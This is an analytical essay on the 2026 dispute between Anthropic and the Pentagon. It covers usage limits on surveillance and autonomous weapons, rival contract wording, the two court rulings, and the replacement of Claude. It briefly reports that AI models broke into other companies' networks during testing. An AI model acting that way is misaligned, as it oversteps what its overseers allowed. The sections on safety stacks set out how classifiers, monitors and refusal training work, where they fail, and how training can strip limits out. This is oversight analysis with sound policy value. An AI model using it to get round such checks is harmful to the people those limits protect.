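Whistleblower law is little help to an engineer who objects to a lawful military use. An AI laboratory that wants to rule out such a use usually has to get the military to agree to the limit in a contract. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work and signed an agreement with OpenAI that has differently worded limits.

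### From the July 2025 awards to the break with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, by The Intercept, which obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies Anthropic's award as an "other transaction" agreement, so the two sides negotiated most of its terms.

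Anthropic was already supplying the military through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers let them analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

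In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 9 strategy memorandum then extended the demand to every contract for AI services, requiring "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Such a clause lets the military use a product for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

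Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months trading drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the department had associated with sabotage by hostile groups. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

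Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

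### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It had faced the same demand before, when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil and OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept that (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*).

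The published parts of the February agreement allow any lawful use and limit surveillance and autonomous weapons to what existing laws and department policies permit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "rushed." By March 2, after protests from employees and customers, he had published an amendment that forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names three, including the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

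OpenAI claimed limits on the same two subjects over which Anthropic had lost its military business. The Pentagon seems to have objected mainly to who would enforce the limits. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that officials were furious at the idea that Anthropic could have any say over how the Pentagon used technology in its operations. Tillipman also identifies enforcement as the main difference, writing that Anthropic reportedly wanted to enforce its limits itself, while OpenAI let the government interpret the limits it had set.

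Google and xAI also made follow-up agreements for classified networks, but much less is known about them. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release them when it published its account in September 2026. OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight," which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they may not include the follow-up agreements, where one would appear.

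### Who interprets each wording

| Wording | Who decides what it means | Evidence needed to prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition (Anthropic's two limits) | Both sides, until one gives way or a court rules | Records of how the military used the model |
| Limit set by existing law and policy (OpenAI, February) | The department's lawyers | The same records and a legal opinion, which may be secret |
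| "Consistent with applicable laws" (OpenAI, March) | The department's lawyers | The same records and a legal opinion |
| "Intentionally" (OpenAI, March) | Officials who describe the purpose of a task | The same records and proof of what the user meant to do |
| No use by intelligence agencies (OpenAI, March) | Either side, with little room for argument | A list of the accounts with access |

A flat prohibition still needs definitions. "Mass" surveillance could begin at a thousand people or a million, and "lethal autonomous warfare" might include a ship's automatic defenses against missiles. But under a flat prohibition, the military cannot make a forbidden use permissible by changing its own policy or getting a new opinion from its lawyers.

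When a contract's limits refer to existing law and policy, the department can both interpret and change the policies it wrote. If the department had approved an autonomous weapon under its own Directive 3000.09, OpenAI could hardly argue that using its model in that weapon broke the contract's limit on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today." That wording could help if a rewritten directive dropped the requirement for human judgment, but even the 2023 text lets officials decide how much judgment is "appropriate." The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how it handles later policy changes.

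The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could describe the surveillance ban as supporting those laws, or it could limit the ban to what they already forbid. Suppose the department buys phone location records from a data broker, and its lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant to analyze them. Using the model to track Americans' movements would break the ban under the first reading but not the second. Tillipman thinks the structure of the published text favors the second reading.

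The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. An analyst might ask the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and the map might include 40 Americans, with notes on their travel and finances. The analyst did not intend to watch them, so the department could argue that the ban does not apply, even if it keeps the notes. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results or setting a procedure for handling them. The contract could also have used "knowingly" as the False Claims Act defines it, so that refusing to check would be no excuse. An office that ran such searches daily would then struggle to call the results accidental.

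OpenAI's surveillance ban is broader than Anthropic's in that it omits the word "mass," so it could protect a single person. The exclusion of intelligence agencies is the easiest limit to check, because it depends on who uses the model, not why. However, OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this exclusion, which leaves some doubt about whether it is a binding term.

### Finding a breach and doing something about it

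Anthropic had little chance of discovering a breach of either limit because it could not see the military's prompts. It also could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. His answer is believable because the military ran the model on its own systems or a contractor's.

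Asking how the military used its technology also turned out to be risky for Anthropic. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited such a conversation as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the designation, Anthropic told the department that it did not object to the use. Other suppliers may conclude that they should not ask about uses. OpenAI says it can check for breaches itself through its staff and technical controls, but how well that works depends on who runs the model after the contract is signed.

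A supplier that discovers a breach has few remedies. Under an ordinary procurement contract, it would usually have to keep working and claim compensation later through the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not cover other transaction agreements, under which a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI did not say which kind of agreement it signed in February. The agreement appears in the released papers as an update to the July 2025 prototype deal, so it may well be an other transaction agreement.

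Compensation would be a poor remedy for illegal surveillance, because the laboratory would have lost little and the people under surveillance, who did not sign the contract, probably could not enforce it. The laboratory might be able to end the agreement, but only after the illegal use had happened, and the government might keep using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies are also supposed to stop suppliers from switching such systems off.

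If the military uses a model inside software from an integrator such as Palantir, the limits may be in a commercial contract between the integrator and the laboratory. The laboratory's own agreement with the Pentagon may not cover that use at all.

The agreement could have included a more useful remedy by requiring officials to report suspected breaches to an inspector with the right clearance, who could suspend one use without interrupting the rest of the service. That would address much of the department's concern about losing a model during an operation, and the supplier would not have to monitor the military.

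### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

In September 2026 the contract papers showed that a customer can also deal with a supplier's limits by asking for a model that seldom applies them. One paper listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver and defined them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

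The paper was a version of an update to the July 2025 agreement. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an update with the same number. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" It said the paper appeared to be an early draft from the department, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

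The government gave several different answers:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nobody had marked the paper as a draft.
- A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time.
- Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, suggested it might be a draft, promised a full explanation, and then stopped replying.
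- Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.
- A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's denial is more complete than the Pentagon's, which would still be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The signed update from February 6 would settle the matter. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published both denials, and its opinion of the company does not affect the documents' wording.

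The department asked for the phrase, even if OpenAI rejected it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards, but the department may have had a more ordinary purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An agency that studies diseases has good reasons to ask about them, and a military analyst needs answers that a member of the public should not get.

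But "minimal" is a poor specification for either purpose, because it sets no refusal rate and does not identify the requests that the model should stop refusing. A program office that wanted to correct mistaken refusals could list types of request, set a maximum refusal rate for each, and exclude the uses that the contract forbids. Without such a list, the department could treat a refusal to track Americans as a defect for OpenAI to repair.

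### Two laws and two rulings

The department excluded Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
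| First ruling | March 26: temporarily blocked the government's actions | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the record "slim", mainly a four-page memo from Michael. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also set aside the order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Her ruling covered termination orders from eight other agencies, including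 the Treasury and the State Department, according to MeriTalk. But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

Michael replied that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was probably relying on the second designation, which only the D.C. Circuit can review.

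That court upheld it on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI litigation, explains the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. He also held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the company had since made its case to the department and lost.

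Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to require deception because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage." In her view, Anthropic had openly enforced a restriction that the government disliked. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

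The two laws are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each one covers. The courts disagree more directly about why the government acted. The February ultimatum supports the D.C. majority, because Hegseth's threat depended on whether Anthropic signed, not on whether it stopped criticizing him. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. The ultimatum also weakens the claim of a security threat, because Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting one clause that would not have changed its technical ability to alter Claude.

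The majority's reasoning could apply to other laboratories, since they all train new versions of their models and decide what those versions refuse. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but its concern follows from the majority's definition. A laboratory that insists on a flat prohibition could now lose the military's contractors as customers, as well as the military.

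Neither case was over in late 2026. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing. That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

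In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March order in April. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal until the D.C. case was resolved, and it was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Meanwhile, the D.C. ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

### Who should decide what the military may do

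The department's basic argument is that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the military acts within the law. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes the department's position as a claim that it must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

There is also a practical argument against such limits. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank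 aligned with Trump, objected that her ruling discounts the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

This is a strong argument for buying from another company, but a much weaker one for labeling Anthropic a security risk or telling contractors to stop all business with it. The department could have accepted Amodei's repeated offers to help it move to another supplier.

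Anthropic made two separate arguments for its limits, one of them about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Defense suppliers often make similar statements, for example when an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed, but the military can normally accept the risk and go ahead. The reliability argument supports a duty for Anthropic to explain the danger clearly, and perhaps a right to refuse responsibility for the result. It does not by itself justify a veto, and it would lose force as models improved.

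The other argument was about rights. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." Each record about a person may be legal to obtain, but a model that combines millions of them can reveal things that officials once needed a warrant and a team of investigators to find out. This concern would become more serious as models improved. It is also harder for a company to raise against a government, because the company is in effect arguing that the law should forbid something it now allows. Anthropic can decline to take part, but it cannot make the practice illegal, and another laboratory can supply the same service.

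### Contracts in place of legislation

Tillipman argues that these disputes should never have depended on procurement. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can agree to change it without public debate. In March, Altman announced new terms on surveillance in a post on X. Americans who might be surveilled had no part in the negotiation and still cannot read the full agreement.

The government can also spread a policy through contracts without a vote. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would extend the "any lawful" purpose requirement to them. The clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. If the agency adopts it, a laboratory could face the same choice over a tax or immigration system that Anthropic faced over a military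 one.

Tillipman is right that a clause restating the law adds little protection. The Fourth Amendment binds the government whether or not OpenAI's contract mentions it. The clause at most gives the company grounds to complain about a violation, and the company may never learn of one. Congress could instead define domestic surveillance to include analysis of purchased data, require officials to report breaches, and let the people affected sue.

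However, Congress may take years to agree on such a law, and the law could be as vague as the existing standard for human judgment. A contractual limit that the military respects would protect people in the meantime. It would also show legislators what limits the military can accept, and a department that had signed a clear prohibition would struggle to argue later that no army could operate under one.

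Competition makes contractual limits hard to maintain. Altman told his employees that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A laboratory that keeps a strict limit may lose the work to such a rival, leaving the public no better protected. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms it had accepted, which would have reduced this pressure. Even then, a later secretary could demand new terms from all of them, while only Congress could repeal limits set by statute.

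## Who controls the model after the contract is signed

A contract can forbid a use of an AI model, but only someone who controls the computers can stop that use as it happens. The operator, who runs the software that sends prompts to the model and returns its answers, can record every prompt, filter prompts and answers, and switch the service off. For a military user, the operator may be the laboratory, the military itself, or an integrator such as Palantir.

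### From the laboratory's servers to a military screen

The simplest way to supply a model is through a cloud service. The user's prompts go to servers that the laboratory runs or rents, and the laboratory can change the model or its filters at any time. Classified networks are closed to the public internet, so the second way is to run a copy of the model inside them. The third is through an integrator, which builds the model into its own product, and the military user may never deal with the laboratory.

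| Route | Who can read prompts and answers | Who can change the model | Who controls the filters | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own cloud service | The laboratory, within its privacy terms | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Claude on military systems | The military and its contractors | Anthropic can supply a replacement, which the department tests first | Anthropic's monitor scores prompts but cannot block them | The military and its contractors |
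| OpenAI on a classified cloud, by its own account | Not stated, but checking for breaches requires some access | OpenAI supplies new versions; the approval process is not public | OpenAI | OpenAI could end the contract after a breach |
| Model inside an integrator's platform | The integrator and the military | The laboratory supplies versions and the integrator chooses among them | The integrator can add its own | The integrator or the military |

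The last row describes a typical arrangement because the contracts between laboratories and integrators are private. Claude reached the military through integrators' platforms, so the second and fourth rows overlap.

The details about Claude come from the undisputed facts in the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic made for national security users. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department or a main contractor, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The deployed copy does not change by itself, so an improvement requires a new model, which the cloud companies and the department test before approving. The testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses.

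The government conceded at a court hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, although an audit was under way, S&P Global reported.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit asked the two sides more broadly whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. It clearly can before delivery, through training. The department's tests offer partial protection, since testers can find a refusal they think to provoke but could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

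An integrator has a different kind of control, over what the model receives and what the user sees. Toh and Mullins describe how Palantir's Maven platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Suppose an analyst using the invented targeting aid asks which trucks on a road look suspicious. The integrator's software might fetch the video records, add instructions that the analyst never sees, choose a model to answer, and turn the answer into a ranked list. If the laboratory's model wrote that the third truck could be a school bus, the integrator's list might leave that out, and the analyst would not see the warning.

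### What a safety stack can block

A safety stack is the set of protections a laboratory runs around its model. Access controls limit who can use the model and how much. The laboratory trains the model to refuse certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers score each prompt, each answer, or both, and can block anything above a set score. Monitoring systems check for patterns across many requests and may send suspicious ones to a person.

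Setting the score involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold for recognizing vehicles. Suppose analysts send 10,000 requests a day, one of which is forbidden, and a classifier catches 90 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. It would stop the forbidden request nine days out of ten, but it would also block about 200 legitimate requests every day. The same problem arises wherever forbidden uses are rare. The laboratory can block fewer legitimate requests by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the forbidden ones.

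Domestic surveillance is especially hard for a classifier to recognize. A request to summarize somebody's travel looks the same whether the person is a foreign arms dealer or an American nurse. The classifier needs data on who the person is, which may be in the integrator's database. It also has to analyze many requests together, because a thousand ordinary searches can amount to mass surveillance.

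Commercial Claude has training and classifiers that can intervene. Claude Gov has the training, but its monitor only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In practice, Anthropic's two limits depended on the model's training and the customer's promise.

OpenAI claims to have kept much more control. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it has "full discretion" over the safety stack it runs, deploys only through the cloud, and does not supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop." OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers to check independently that nobody crosses its limits. It also criticized other laboratories for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. This is a fair description of Claude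 Gov, although it comes from a competitor.

OpenAI's design could work better than a contract alone, because a classifier can stop a request before anyone acts on the answer. Tillipman thinks it may be the most meaningful protection available. But OpenAI published its description the day after it reached the agreement, when the company was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, so it was at least partly describing what it planned to build. OpenAI also did not explain what "in the loop" means. Researchers could discover a breach if they read blocked requests every day, but probably not if their role is to advise on the next model. The explanation might be in the blacked-out section on system oversight.

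OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, since that would require running the model on the weapon. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep operating after an enemy jams its radio. If the radio works, though, a drone could send pictures to a model in the cloud and attack whatever the model selects. This would be slower and less reliable than running the model on the drone, and it would give OpenAI a chance to notice.

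The department excluded Anthropic and ended up with OpenAI, which says it can change its filters while the military is using the system. Anthropic had no means of interfering with its software after delivery, yet the department had called it a danger partly because it might do so. Concern about remote interference therefore does not fully explain the department's choice. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared more about who interpreted the contract.

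### When a filter blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's agreement lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes," and OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters. Tillipman asks which prevails when a filter blocks a lawful use. The public parts of the agreement do not resolve this.

Secretary Hegseth's January order suggests how the department would answer. Besides requiring "any lawful use" language, it calls for models without "usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department does not want a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's policy. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, to exclude filters against hackers or stolen passwords. But the order makes no exception for filters, and a filter that enforces a company's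 limit on surveillance is hard to separate from the policy behind it.

In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He did not describe the filters as binding on the government, and his account implies that they will last as long as the department wants the model enough to put up with them.

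Control could therefore shift from OpenAI to the department over time. When a filter blocks a request, OpenAI has control at first because the block has already taken effect. By the following week, the department can complain, send the work to another laboratory, or ask for a version that blocks less. President Trump's June memorandum strengthens the department's position, because suppliers are not supposed to make material changes to such systems without the government's approval. A new filter that stops analysts from doing something they could do before might count as a material change. If so, OpenAI would need the government's approval to tighten its own safeguards.

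The government has good reasons to want notice of filter updates. An update can break a working system as badly as a new model can, and testers who approved the model with last month's filters have not tested the combination now in use. But a laboratory that discovers a new way to trick its model may need to respond within hours. The parties could allow emergency changes immediately, with testing afterward, and let a named officer override the filter in an urgent case when it wrongly blocks a request. The system would report each override to an inspector with the right clearance. The military would then not have to wait for OpenAI during an attack, and if an officer used the override for surveillance, someone outside the officer's unit would have a record of it.

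A laboratory can also build its limits into the model itself, rather than into filters, by training a special military version. The military cannot easily remove these limits, but the laboratory cannot fix them quickly either. They may be the only technical limits left when the laboratory can't run filters, as with Claude Gov. Training can also remove limits, which is why the disputed request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" mattered.

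### Joint work under the 2025 agreements

The four July 2025 agreements also gave the laboratories a role in the department's planning. The Intercept found that all four had an "information sharing" provision. The laboratories could receive test questions for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and what future models might do. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and hold seminars on "responsible AI."

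Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through an imagined crisis. The companies would also provide "risk forecasting," or predictions of what could go wrong with their next models. The department wanted to use this exchange to help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's February amendment went further and let the company's engineers work in "warfighting support settings," including the regional commands that run operations.

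This could make the models safer. A laboratory that has never seen a targeting screen cannot guess that an analyst gets 20 seconds per target, or that the software hides the age of a record. An engineer at a command could see both and tell colleagues to make the model flag old data first. The exercises might also reveal a dangerous use before anyone tries it in a war. The laboratories also know things about their unreleased models that no outside adviser can.

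Critics expect the influence to run the other way. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the laboratories have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. She also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to advise on safeguards, because both had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Those disclosures also show that the companies sometimes report embarrassing failures, which could support the opposite conclusion. But the conflict of interest remains, because a company that predicts serious trouble with its next model may lose a sale.

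Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thinks the papers cast doubt on the laboratories' claimed limits, because the companies had already agreed to help build "autonomous systems." That phrase is too broad to prove a contradiction, since it could mean weapons, supply trucks or software that files reports. The papers also record what the companies promised, and outsiders do not know how many exercises took place or whether anyone changed a model as a result.

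It matters a lot whom the embedded staff report to. An engineer at a command works all day with people who need the system to work, and will probably come to share their goals. Sharing those goals helps with repairing software, but much less with deciding whether a use has crossed a limit. OpenAI distinguishes its deployed engineers from its safety researchers, which is a good start if the researchers can see the same evidence as the engineers and report to someone who isn't responsible for the contract. The department should also withhold some of its test questions from the laboratories so that it can still test the models on unfamiliar cases.

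### Replacing Claude

Anthropic's exclusion tested how much the military depended on one laboratory. After President Trump ordered Claude phased out, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department on March 5 to remove it from all systems within 180 days, by September 1. The order also covered the department's contractors.

The department was slow to begin replacing Anthropic's products. On March 17 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the ones used in the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Central Command had reportedly used Claude in that campaign after the ban, including to identify targets. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing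 to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Deadlines also varied within the department. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a memo that Breaking Defense had obtained. TechNews described this deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's, which suggests that the department had by then given itself more time.

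On August 31 the department announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The best public figure for classified systems comes from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who said on September 10 that "about 90%" of the work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier and the rest was on track to finish moving by the end of September.

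Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. If it counted systems, the remaining tenth could include the hardest ones. He also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results, and he had led the dispute with Anthropic. An official at the same conference said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence against the new models, because the official blamed the lack of features such as the ability to build agents, which the department could add to any of those models.

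In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited March reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But Michael's figure is more recent, and he was in a position to know, so most of the move had probably happened by then. It is not publicly known whether the replacements do the work equally well.

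The department needed more than six months to leave Anthropic, and could do so partly because Claude kept running in the meantime. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the deployed copies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want to. He said his priority was that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations" (Fortune, 2026). In a similar dispute with a laboratory that ran its model from its own cloud, the department might have much less time to leave.

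Anthropic could refuse the department's terms, but doing so could put its other contracts at risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence in court that the designation could lead to canceled contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That could be far more than the $200 million ceiling of its July 2025 agreement.

Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and the department now wants several. This weakens each laboratory's bargaining position, because the military can send work to a competitor. It also weakens the department's argument that a supplier's limit amounts to a veto. If the military can use Grok or Gemini for a task that OpenAI refuses, OpenAI's refusal does not prevent the military from doing it.

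The department has less freedom to replace its integrator, Palantir. It apparently replaced the model inside Maven months before it finished elsewhere, and Palantir's platform stayed in place throughout. Replacing Palantir would mean moving the data and screens and changing the working habits of thousands of users. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee such systems, starting with the data, and they accept that this would cost more at first. Until it does, the military may find it harder to replace Palantir, which decides how the military uses the models, than to switch laboratories.
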